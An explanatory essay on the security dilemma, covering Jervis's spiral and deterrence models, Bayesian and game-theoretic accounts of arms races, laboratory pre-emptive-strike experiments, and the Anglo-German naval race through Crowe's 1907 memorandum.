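# How one side's moves are read as hostile intent: arms races, distrust, and expansion that looks like arming

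## How a defensive move can start an arms race

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The term comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain how governments that would all rather live in peace can end up in arms races and occasionally wars. The same dilemma can arise between any parties that can hurt one another, cannot know one another's intentions, and have no higher authority to turn to.

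Two neighbours can start an arms race even if neither wants the other's land. In a hypothetical case, two families, the Hales and the Marrs, farm on either side of a stream, far from the nearest police. Thieves take some of the Hales' sheep, so the Hales buy a rifle. The Marrs don't know about the thieves. They see that the Hales can now shoot them from the porch, so they buy two rifles and a large dog. The Hales know why they bought their own rifle, but can't see why honest neighbours would need two, so they order more ammunition. By winter both families have spent their savings and sleep worse than they did in spring.

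The Hales weighed the price of the rifle against the sheep, but they did not consider how much it would frighten the Marrs. That fright is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. Factory smoke is the textbook case, but with fright, some of the harm returns to the person who caused it. The frightened neighbour arms, and the first buyer now faces two rifles. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the starting point for most later work, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that statesmen who overlook this effect think money is the only cost of their arms, and so have one less reason to limit their purchases.

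A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer ranked three outcomes. Britain would gain a "defensive advantage" if it built alone, and Russia would gain an "offensive" one if it built alone. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. He favoured building. The memorandum omits the case in which neither side builds, and its writer described the same kind of railway as defensive if Britain built it and offensive if Russia did.

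The Marrs became alarmed because they could not tell whether the Hales were security seekers or expansionists. A security seeker wants only to be safe and would not attack or coerce others if it felt secure. An expansionist would try to gain at others' expense even if it were already secure. Game theorists call a player's private information, here its motives, its type. The Hales know that they are security seekers, but the Marrs can only estimate the Hales' type. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), measures mistrust by the probability that one side assigns to the other being the bad type, here an expansionist.

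A rifle on the Hales' porch can affect the Marrs in two ways, which are often confused. First, it increases the Hales' capability to harm them. This matters even if the Marrs' opinion of the Hales stays the same, because people change. Jervis makes the same point about governments, which cannot bind their successors however content they are today. Second, the Marrs may infer worse motives from the rifle. An act that adds nothing to anyone's strength can still have this second effect if it is the sort of thing only a bad neighbour would do.

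### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he argued that wherever groups live side by side without being united under a higher authority, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it. Each therefore gathers power, which makes the others less secure. They prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on." Herz thought the pattern was as old as history and that the two armed blocs of his own day were an extreme form of it.

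The historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea in the same years. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, Butterfield (1950) said that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, he said, the historian often finds that both sides were half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that both faced a predicament neither had made alone. *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, recounts that Butterfield's 1951 book held out no hope that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

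Jervis argued that the spiral of fear and arming varies in strength. If it always ran its full course, he wrote in 1978, the obvious question would be "why are we not all dead?" His 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, had already compared the spiral with a rival account in which fear is not the cause of conflict.

### Two models with opposite advice

In the spiral model, security seekers misread each other's defensive moves and so drive each other to arm. In the deterrence model, the other side really is expansionist, and restraint invites it to advance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, teaching notes on Jervis's chapter, describes how events go wrong in each model. In a spiral, a government punishes or threatens a rival, expecting better behaviour. The rival, angry or afraid, behaves worse, and the government concludes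 that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, two mistakes lead to war. First, a government makes concessions, expecting goodwill, but the rival takes them for weakness and asks for more. Then, when the government finally takes a firm stand, the rival does not believe it, goes too far and sets off a war.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | To be safe | To gain at others' expense |
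| How the rival sees the mover | As a possible attacker | As harmless, perhaps weak |
| Effect of more arms | The rival takes fright and arms | The rival holds back |
| Effect of restraint | The rival calms down | The rival advances |
| Advice | Reassure | Stand firm |

The advice is opposite because the same move has opposite effects on a frightened rival and a greedy one. How the rival sees the mover matters as much as what the rival wants. *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992) lists the assumptions behind the deterrence model, including that the adversary already understands that the defender means no harm. A government that believes its rival understands this will see every protest from the rival as pretence.

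Jervis gives an example of this belief. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate hearing that the new NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Jervis sees two linked failures of empathy here. The side that arms first does not notice that its arms frighten its rival, so when the rival arms in reply, it does not consider fear as the reason. The MIT notes add that people blame circumstances for their own harsh conduct and assume that the other side knows about those circumstances.

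States can also make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressor as if it were merely afraid. British leaders in the 1930s had concluded from the First World War that arms and alliances breed wars nobody wants, so they were inclined to see Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Jervis thinks their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted only security, but it "helped destroy Europe." Someone who has just learned about the security dilemma may likewise see it where it doesn't exist.

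It is hard to choose between the models because a state's behaviour seldom shows whether it is greedy or insecure. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, pointed out that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and that if conduct alone settled the matter, governments would know when they were in a security dilemma and would do something about it. The distinction between the two kinds of state can also blur. In 1799 the French government wanted only to keep what the Revolution had already won, but it decided that the way to do so was to attack, so its neighbours could take little comfort from its motive. Glaser also objects that neither model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure, which arms would deter and provoke at the same time. In his later essay, *Fear Factor* (2024), he writes that the standard prescription for a greedy state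 is to deter it, while for an insecure one the solution "is not so simple."

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether the available means make it easier to take or destroy than to protect. The second is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell offensive means from defensive ones, or military from civilian ones.

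The balance between attack and defence affects whether an arms race dies down or escalates. Suppose that one dollar of defence cancels two dollars of attack. If one side spends $100 on arms, its neighbour can restore its own safety with $50, the first side answers with $25, and total spending levels off at $200. If it instead takes $120 to cancel $100, each reply is larger than the last, and the race stops only when a side reaches the limit of its budget. The balance also determines whether striking first gives an advantage in a crisis. If it does, two governments that both want peace may each attack for fear that the other will do so first.

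The other variable is distinguishability, or whether defensive means look different from offensive ones. When they do, a side that wants only security can protect itself without alarming others, who can infer its aims from what it buys. Had the Hales put a heavy lock on the sheepfold, the Marrs would not have worried. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
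|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers buy what expansionists buy, and attacking is the best protection | A security dilemma, but a mild one: all sides can be fairly safe at once |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; arms give warning | Doubly stable: no reason for a security seeker to buy offensive arms |

Jervis thought that the top right-hand case fits most of history, because attacking is usually harder than defending but few armies can only defend. Governments act on the case they believe they are in, and before 1914 European governments acted as if they were close to the top left. Statesmen remembered Bismarck's quick victories, believed that whoever moved first would win, and saw little difference between an army meant for defence and one meant for attack. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the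 defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis concluded that Europe would have been in the bottom right-hand case if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

Critics have challenged both variables. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga argued that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is facing. Even fortifications can look threatening, because a wall on one frontier frees an army to attack across another. Germany's foreign minister said roughly this in 1936 about the forts on Germany's western border. Jervis conceded that some cases are hard to classify but agreed with the British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, who replied that many cases are clear even if the line is blurred. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) rejects the scheme more thoroughly. Rosato argues that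 because no authority stands above states, great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete. If he is right, the four cases differ at most in degree.

### What the purchase of a rifle proves

The Marrs have seen a rifle and want to know how likely its owners are to be expansionists. Suppose they think that 10% of families are expansionists and that an expansionist family buys a rifle 90% of the time. The answer also depends on the share of harmless families who would buy one, which the Marrs are likely to overlook.

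Picture 1,000 families. A hundred are expansionists, and 90 of those arm. Of the 900 security seekers, say that 60% arm, because there are thieves about. That makes 540. So 630 families have rifles, 90 of them are expansionists, and the chance that an armed family is a bad one is 90 in 630, or about 14%. If instead only 10% of security seekers arm, 90 of them have rifles, exactly as many as the expansionists, and the chance is 50%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With *s* for the share of security seekers who arm:

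chance of an expansionist, given arms = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *s*)

The same rifle can raise the Marrs' estimate from 10% to 14% or to 50%, depending only on *s*. Good observers reason about *s* without the algebra. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack it successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was saying that a security seeker in Germany's position would hardly ever keep arming, and he was right about Germany.

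If *s* rises to 90%, harmless and dangerous families arm equally often, and the formula gives 10%, the same probability the Marrs started with. When both types are equally likely to make a move, neither making it nor holding back is evidence of intent.

In Jervis's worst world, security seekers have to buy the same arms as expansionists, so their purchases reveal the least about their motives. Jervis had suggested that governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives from its forces. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, objected that this is a logical mistake, because a government without new information should not change its estimate. If he is right, the simplest account of the spiral does not explain why two security seekers would ever grow more hostile.

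A defensive move can put two sides in more danger even if neither thinks worse of the other. The more a party stands to lose from an attack, the less doubt about its neighbour it can tolerate. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version of the game, each player acts either peacefully or aggressively. Two peaceful players get 1 each, and two aggressive ones get 0. Let a player who attacks a peaceful opponent get 0.5, and one who stays peaceful and is attacked lose 2. If the Marrs expect a harmless neighbour to stay peaceful, they do better by staying peaceful too, as long as the chance that the Hales are hostile is below 20%. Now suppose the Hales get a new rifle that raises the loss from an attack from 2 to 6. The threshold drops to just under 8%. If the Marrs put the chance at 10% both before and after the Hales get the rifle, they do better by staying peaceful before and by acting aggressively after.

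Even so, if the Marrs buy a matching rifle and neither family's opinion of the other changes, the two families are roughly back where they started, with less money. Glaser makes this point against Jervis: a rival's reply explains why a state loses what it gained by arming, but not why it ends up less safe than before the build-up. A state ends up less safe only if the new weapons favor whoever shoots first or trust falls.

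Trust falls too far when the observer underestimates *s*. Say that 60% of harmless families in this valley would buy a rifle, but the Marrs guess 10%. They know that they threaten nobody and assume the Hales know it too, so they cannot see what a harmless neighbour would be afraid of. They put the chance that the Hales mean harm at 50%, when the right answer was 14%, and they arm. The Hales then make the same mistake about the Marrs. Each harmless family now thinks there is a 50% chance that the other means harm, and each has the other's rifle as evidence. Glaser notes that trust can fall even if the observer only thinks it possible that the mover felt safe.

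*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) formally models an arms race between players who make no errors of reasoning, and finds that build-ups still raise suspicion. Security seekers differ in how frightened they are. The trusting ones can hold off arming and the fearful ones cannot, so harmless families make up a smaller share of those with rifles than of the valley as a whole. The step from 10% to 14% is a small example of this effect, since the Marrs have reasoned correctly and now trust the Hales less.

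By the same logic, security seekers can reduce distrust by not arming. If 60% of harmless families arm, a family that does not arm has under a 3% chance of being expansionist. In Kydd's model, states that are weak, or that would lose a great deal in a race or a war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm. Persuading a rival that one is a security seeker is called reassurance, and it works only through a costly signal, an action that an expansionist would lose too much by imitating. A concession without military value does not reassure, because an expansionist would make it too. A frightened state will not make a concession that is too risky, so the range of concessions that can work is fairly narrow.

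Researchers disagree about how often real conflicts are spirals between security seekers. Kydd's later work concluded that such spirals are probably a small share of conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves, because harmless parties tend to recognize each other as harmless. Acemoglu and Wolitzky answer that this holds for a single encounter. If the parties meet repeatedly, and one can misread the other's act without the other knowing it, needless conflict can remain quite likely even as misreadings become vanishingly rare. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are unsure how much they would gain by attacking. They can fail to cooperate even when each is certain that the other is trustworthy, because the certainty runs out at some higher level of "it knows that I know." The paper offers this more as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions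 than as a description of anyone's thoughts. All of these results are theorems about what can happen, so they do not settle how often it does.

To judge a real dispute, one has to estimate both how often a frightened party in the same position would have made the same move and how often the observer thought it would. People rarely make these estimates separately. If the observer's estimate was much too low, better information would have made the observer calmer. If the two estimates agree and the move was still alarming, more information would have changed little, and any remedy had to come from changing the weapons.

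## An arms-race game on paper and first-strike games in the laboratory

The Marrs bought their rifles after they saw one on the Hales' porch. They might have bought them without seeing it, just from wondering what the Hales were thinking. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar just left. Either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

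Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned the story into a game about buying weapons. Two sides choose simultaneously whether to build, so neither has a move by the other to interpret. The trouble starts with doubt about what the other side wants, rather than with a false alarm as in Schelling's own mathematical version.

### How the fear of a few spreads to everyone

Suppose the Hales and the Marrs must each decide today whether to buy a rifle. Buying costs a family *c*, which covers the price and any dislike of keeping a gun in the house. Each family knows its own *c* but not its neighbour's, so *c* is its type. Being the only armed family is worth *m*, and being the only unarmed one costs *d*. A family's payoffs are:

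| | Neighbour buys | Neighbour does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Do not buy** | −*d* | 0 |

A family whose cost is below *m* buys a rifle regardless of what its neighbour does. Baliga and Sjöström call such players truly aggressive, and they correspond to the expansionists. Every other family would prefer that nobody bought, but has to guess what its neighbour will do. If it thinks its neighbour will buy with probability *p*, it expects (1 − *p*)*m* − *c* from buying and −*pd* from not buying. It therefore buys if *c* is less than *m*(1 − *p*) + *dp*.

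So there is a dividing cost, *c\**, below which families buy and above which they don't. The chance *p* must then equal the share of families whose cost is below *c\**, written *F*(*c\**). A family exactly on the line is indifferent, which gives

*c\** = *m*(1 − *F*(*c\**)) + *dF*(*c\**)

Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and *m* is 5. Only 5% of families would then buy regardless of what their neighbours did. The equation reduces to *c\** = 500 / (105 − *d*), so 20% of families buy when *d* is 80, 50% when it is 95, and everyone when it is 100.

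The spread happens through reasoning, in steps. Take *d* = 100. The Marrs know that 5% of families are sure to buy. Buying avoids a 5% risk of losing 100 and brings a 95% chance of gaining 5, which together are worth 9.75, so any family with a cost below 9.75 buys too. The Hales can work this out as well. They now face a 9.75% risk, so buying is worthwhile for every family with a cost below about 14, which raises the risk again.

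| Share of families that buy | *d* = 80 | *d* = 95 | *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who would buy regardless | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Adding those who fear them | 8.8% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Adding those who fear all of these | 11.6% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| After ten steps | 18.9% | 32.6% | 40.1% |
| Where it ends | 20% | 50% | 100% |

Each step adds fewer families than the one before. When *d* is 80, each new group is 75% as large as the last, and the process fades out before it reaches the whole valley. When *d* is 100, each is 95% as large, and the groups add up to the whole valley. Every family then buys a rifle, at an average cost of 50, though all of them would have preferred that nobody bought one.

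Baliga and Sjöström's theorem covers cases in which *d* exceeds every possible cost, so that any family would arm if it were sure its neighbour was arming. With evenly spread costs, the race is then certain for any *m* above zero, even if only one family in a million is expansionist. This is a stronger result than the Marrs' mistake about the Hales' rifle, because nobody in the game misjudges anything. But it assumes that everyone follows the reasoning all the way through and knows that everyone else will. At *d* = 100, it takes fourteen steps of "they will expect us to expect" before even half the families buy, and a family that stopped after three would expect only 14% of its neighbours to be armed.

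The more dangerous it is to be caught unarmed, the less an observer can infer about a family's intentions from its rifle. At *d* = 80, a quarter of the armed families would have armed regardless. At *d* = 95 the share is one in ten, and at *d* = 100 it is one in twenty, the same as in the valley as a whole.

Two changes to the game stop the spread. The first is a gap in the range of costs. Suppose *d* is still 100 and 5% of families are still aggressive, but every other family has a cost above 60. A family at 60 buys only if it puts the risk above 58%. The risk is 5%, so none of the other families buys. The second change is to make one side's cost public, because a spiral of this kind needs doubt on both sides. If everyone knows that the Marrs' cost is 50, the Hales can reason that the Marrs have no wish to arm against an unarmed neighbour, and the Marrs know that the Hales can reason this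 way. Unless the Hales are among the aggressive 5%, the two families can then settle on buying nothing.

### What talk can do

It isn't obvious that shouting across the stream before choosing would help the families. Game theorists call messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs cheap talk, and a treaty that no court can enforce is cheap talk too. Every family wants its neighbour to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has a reason to claim to be peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk is particularly weak in games like this one.

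The natural arrangement, in which tough families say "Hawk" and gentle ones say "Dove", also fails. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if a single cost divides the two groups, both sides arm with certainty. Saying "Hawk" frightens the neighbour into buying, so the toughest families would rather say "Dove".

They found a stranger arrangement that does work, in which the toughest and gentlest families say Dove and those in between say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither buys. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both buy. If both say Dove, the tough families buy and the gentle ones don't.

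Solving their equations for *m* = 5 and *d* = 120, values at which every family would buy if no one spoke, shows why people would stick to this. Families with costs below 21 falsely say Dove, those with costs from 21 to 36 say Hawk, and the remaining 64% truthfully say Dove. When two families both say Dove, each faces a 25% chance that the other is lying. At those odds, a rifle is worth buying only for a family with a cost below about 33. Because every family with a cost between 21 and 36 has said Hawk, there is a gap in costs among the families that said Dove, of the kind that stops the spread.

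A middling family with a cost of 30 has good reason to say Hawk. If it says Dove, it must either stay unarmed and risk facing a neighbour who lied and bought a rifle, or pay for a rifle every time. If it says Hawk, it knows what the neighbour will do and avoids the expense whenever it meets another Hawk. The most aggressive families gain nothing from that certainty because they will buy anyway. They want the neighbour unarmed, which happens 64% of the time when they say Dove and 15% when they say Hawk.

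In this example, talk cuts the chance that both families arm from 100% to 30%. Nobody buys in 43% of meetings, and in the remaining 27% a liar arms against an honest neighbour. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can bring the chance of a race as close to zero as one likes if aggressive types are rare enough, but they may have to be very rare. With *d* still at 120, nobody buys in 63% of meetings if 1% are aggressive types, and in 85% if one in a thousand are.

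Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can prevent some arms races only if aggressive types sometimes arm alone against peaceful opponents, because stopping them would require getting them to confess that they are aggressive. Their example is the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler accepted a fleet 35% the size of Britain's and did not intend to keep to it. Talk also fails if the two sides ignore it, which is always possible, or if the advantage of striking first is so large that most players would do it even to a neighbour they trusted. Nor can talk solve Schelling's original problem, because assurances about intentions don't repair a faulty alarm.

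*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that meet generation after generation. Each member remembers only whether the other side seemed hostile last time, and that memory may be wrong. Members can send a reassuring message at some loss to themselves, and peaceful ones do so only when they have an alarming memory. If the messages stay private, fewer conflicts break out, but those that do last as long as they would without messages. If there is even a small chance that a message leaks, the groups can get stuck, either keeping the peace for good after one public success or never trusting each other again after one public failure. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend private channels unless the public can be relied on to take a success as a reason to forgive.

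Sorokin and Winter's *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models a confrontation that could end in disaster at any moment. Each side decides how long to hold out but is unsure how much winning would be worth to it. When two evenly matched sides both learn more about their own stakes, disaster becomes less likely, because the side with little to gain gives in sooner. Higher stakes make disaster more likely. So a government may contribute to peace by working out how much winning is worth to it, even if it learns nothing about its rival.

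All of this applies only where arming provokes arming, which the 2004 game assumes. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), a tough move makes the other side more inclined to be tough if a conflict would cause small losses and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the other side more inclined to back down, as in the deterrence model.

### A red button and two strangers

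Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether people would attack a stranger out of fear alone. Two players at separate computers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to press a red button or leave it alone. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000, and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money, so nobody could gain by striking. Almost half the players pressed.

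There is fairly clean evidence that they pressed out of fear rather than spite. When the experimenters gave other players a partner who had no button, only one of those 26 players pressed. These players had no strike to fear, but they could still have pressed out of spite, since a successful striker ends up with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500.

The fear was less clearly a mistake. Suppose both players are equally quick. A player who thinks the partner will press with probability *p* keeps 1,500 − 1,000*p* yen on average by waiting, and 1,400 − 450*p* by pressing. Pressing gives the higher average once *p* is above 18%. Nearly half of the partners did press, so the frightened players had judged their situation correctly, though it was dangerous only because so many players thought it was.

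The same calculation applies to two later versions of the game. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, recruited 399 students, some to play alone and some in teams of three. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, recruited 176 and halved the damage a strike did, from 1,000 yen to 500, to check whether the earlier result depended on strong fear. In all three experiments a strike cost the striker 100 yen.

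| Experiment | Starting sum | Loss if struck | Striking pays if the partner strikes more often than | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2016, one against one | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | about 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

With the milder penalty, most people waited, and waiting was the better bet. The one in five who struck had overestimated the danger. Whether fear was self-justifying thus seems to have depended on what a first strike could do, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

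Dislike of outsiders seems to have mattered little in these experiments. In 2017 the experimenters grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players struck members of their own group and of the other group at the same rate, 19.3%. In 2013 the rates were 29% and 32%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sex made more difference, with 30% of the men striking in 2017 and 5% of the women.

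A replication in China gave weaker support. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, had 140 usable participants at Ningbo University. When the partner could press too, 56.5% pressed, but 32.4% pressed even when the partner could not, compared with one in 26 in Japan. The wording may partly explain the difference, because the Chinese instructions described the red button as a way to prevent the other player from causing a loss, whereas Mifune and colleagues in 2017 avoided words such as "attack" and "defence". Players who faced an armed partner rated their worry at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. They gave the ratings after deciding, so some may have been explaining their choice to themselves.

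Liu and colleagues then added a blue button, which cost each player 10 coins and stopped any further attack. The red button cost the striker 10 coins and the victim 100. Among players whose partner could strike, the share pressing red fell to 13%, and 46% pressed blue. Most of those who had struck earlier evidently wanted protection and chose a harmless form of it when they could. In Jervis's terms, the blue button made defence distinguishable from offence.

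National rivalry weakens this effect without removing it. Gries, in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, reports playing the game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese college students, each facing partners of all three nationalities. According to *War or Peace*, most participants in each country moved from red to blue when they had the choice, whoever they faced. Chinese and Japanese students were more likely to stay on red against each other than against Americans, but only 15% of the Chinese students did so against Japanese partners, and 24% of the Japanese against Chinese ones.

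### Rockets

The button game lasts one round, and players cannot build anything. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, designed a longer game, the first-strike game. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all earnings, can expect little in later rounds and can never strike back. The experimenters used four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and up to 80% of players struck. They also found that mutual trust, where it developed, could reduce hostility considerably.

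*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons. In the experiment, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds, earning a few dollars in each. A player could buy one "rocket" a round for AU$1. A player with more rockets than the opponent could pay AU$1.50 to wipe out everything the opponent had earned and 90% of what the opponent would earn later. If both had the same number, a strike destroyed both. A player who cared only about money would never buy a rocket or strike. A strike in the last round costs AU$1.50 and brings in nothing, so nobody has to arm against one, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

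In the basic version, 13 of 29 pairs ended in a strike. In 12 others, both players bought a rocket in every round, so each spent AU$12 without gaining a lead. In the 17 pairs where one player got ahead, a strike followed at once in nine and later in four more.

Hiding each player's stock from the other cut the number of strikes to three in 29 pairs, one of them an accident, because striking without knowing the other's strength could be suicidal. Players still did not feel safe enough to stop buying rockets, and spent an average of AU$7.60 on them, compared with AU$7.22 when stocks were visible. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, learning one side's motives can prevent a race. In this experiment, players who knew each other's arsenals but could only guess at motives fought more, because they could see when a strike would succeed.

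Abbink and colleagues also gave one player a head start of half a rocket, which made equality impossible. Strikes rose to 21 of 30 pairs, nine of them in the first round. Peace was more likely when the gap was wide. Of the nine pairs that avoided a strike, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too wide for the weaker player to overtake in a single round. In another version, unequal players could bargain each round over how to split AU$7. If they agreed, the split replaced their ordinary earnings, which always totaled less than AU$7. A strike ended the bargaining for good. Only 7 of 26 pairs ended in a strike. The chance to bargain gave players a reason not to strike, but they still wanted protection and again bought about as many rockets as before.

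### From students to governments

The starting sum in the 2017 button game was worth about US$9, and the rocket players left with about US$24 on average. People may be careless with sums like these, or may press a button just because it is there. A bigger limitation is that the experimenters removed expansionism by making it impossible to profit from a strike. The experiments can therefore show that fear is enough to start a fight between people with nothing to gain, but they can't show how many real conflicts start that way, because a government may want its neighbour's territory.

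Governments also decide in groups, and the evidence on groups is mixed. In *What Makes People Go to War* (2016), Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk varied whether players saw their own group as the offensive or the defensive side of a conflict. The wish to protect the group led people to attack pre-emptively as well as in revenge, and removing the threat from the other group led to full peace. In Song's *Preemptive Strikes or not* (2023), threat in a group version of the button game raised people's fear and hope but did not change their behaviour.

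In 2016, Mifune and colleagues gave teams of three five minutes to discuss the decision, which makes them at least closer to a cabinet than one student alone is. Teams facing teams struck about as often as individuals facing individuals. Teams facing one person struck about twice as often, which the experimenters had not predicted. They suggested that a team had more to lose in total, or that it expected a lone opponent to be frightened enough to strike first. If the second explanation is right, a strong side may attack a weak one because it expects the weak side to attack out of fear.

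The button also disarms its victim completely, which few real attacks could do. Missile submarines exist so that a country can still retaliate after a first strike, and the rocket game comes closest to this when the two sides are equal and a strike ruins both. The button players also could not talk to their partners before deciding, so these experiments leave Baliga and Sjöström's more hopeful result about messages untested. The players were mostly anonymous strangers, and the instructions told them exactly what each side stood to gain and lose. Governments have to estimate the other side's gains and losses, and they usually do so with earlier quarrels in mind, as the Chinese and Japanese students did.

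## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898 to 1914

In 1898 Germany, which already had the strongest army in Europe, began to build a battle fleet. Britain had the largest navy in the world and imported more than half of its food by sea. The two governments had quarrelled over colonies since 1884, so each already had a view of the other's character. Their race is a common example of a spiral. Unlike the button games, it left archives that let historians compare what each government guessed about the other with what the other wrote in private.

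### Two navy laws and a battleship

Germany's Navy Law of 1898 provided for a fleet of 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, had Britain in mind from the start. In 1897, in a passage that Weapons and Warfare quotes, he called Britain Germany's "most dangerous enemy" and asked for ships as a "political power factor" against it. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), the plan was for Germany to build two capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three British ones. That would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would then have to accept it as an equal world empire. Until the fleet was ready the British could sink it, so he asked parliament for ships in stages and stayed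 vague about his final aim.

At first the British read less hostility into Germany's naval building than they could have. Lord Selborne, who headed the Admiralty, told the cabinet in 1902 that Germany was building its navy with a view to war with Britain. But until well after 1906 the Admiralty mostly ordered ships with France and Russia in mind.

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which a leading naval yearbook rated as equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, wanted a technical lead over every rival. But the new type made Britain's many older battleships obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. Tirpitz had already decided in 1905 to build the same kind of ship, and a supplementary law of 1906 added six large cruisers to his programme.

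German leaders saw the British moves as part of an encirclement by Britain, France and Russia. They also feared a "Copenhagen", a surprise attack like the one in which Britain captured the Danish fleet in 1807. In December 1904 rumours of such an attack were so strong that the German ambassador to London had to assure the emperor, Wilhelm II, that Britain was not about to start a war. The fear had some basis, because Fisher suggested such a strike to King Edward VII, who dismissed it.

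### Crowe's memorandum and Sanderson's reply

On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office clerk born in Leipzig, sent the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, a long memorandum on what Germany wanted. He went through the quarrels over South-West Africa, Zanzibar, Samoa, the Transvaal and China, and found that in each Germany behaved offensively, Britain gave way, and after a short calm Germany made a new demand. He compared Germany to a blackmailer, who comes back for more each time he is paid.

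Crowe thought two hypotheses could explain Germany's record. Either Germany was aiming at dominance in Europe and at sea, which would eventually threaten England's existence, or it had no such plan and was spreading its trade, culture and influence wherever it could do so peacefully. The fleet seemed to support the first. However, a government with such an ambitious plan would have taken care to keep Britain friendly until its ships were ready, and Germany had done the opposite. He wrote that perhaps Germany "does not really know what she is driving at."

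Crowe added that on either hypothesis Germany would be wise to build the strongest navy it could afford. The fleet was therefore not evidence of intent. In terms of the rifle calculation, he assumed that a harmless Germany was as likely to build such a fleet as a dangerous Germany.

He then argued that Britain did not need to decide between the two, because unplanned growth could turn into deliberate design at any stage. And if growth alone gave Germany command of Europe and the seas, its position would be as great a menace as one won by conquest. This argument depends only on what Germany would be able to do, so it holds even if Britain knew nothing about what Germany wanted.

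Crowe's advice was milder than his history of Anglo-German relations. He thought Britain should welcome German trade, coaling stations and overseas investment. It should not object to the German fleet, because objections would only make the Germans more determined, but it should lay down two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that the race was hopeless. It should also stop making concessions without getting anything in return.

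Crowe's argument is weakest in claiming that one policy suits both hypotheses. If Germany had a plan, it might give up when it saw Britain build two ships for each of its own, but if it had none, it might take those ships as proof that it needed a fleet. Crowe wanted Britain to announce its goodwill publicly as well, but he expected the extra ships to discourage the Germans and did not consider that the ships might frighten them.

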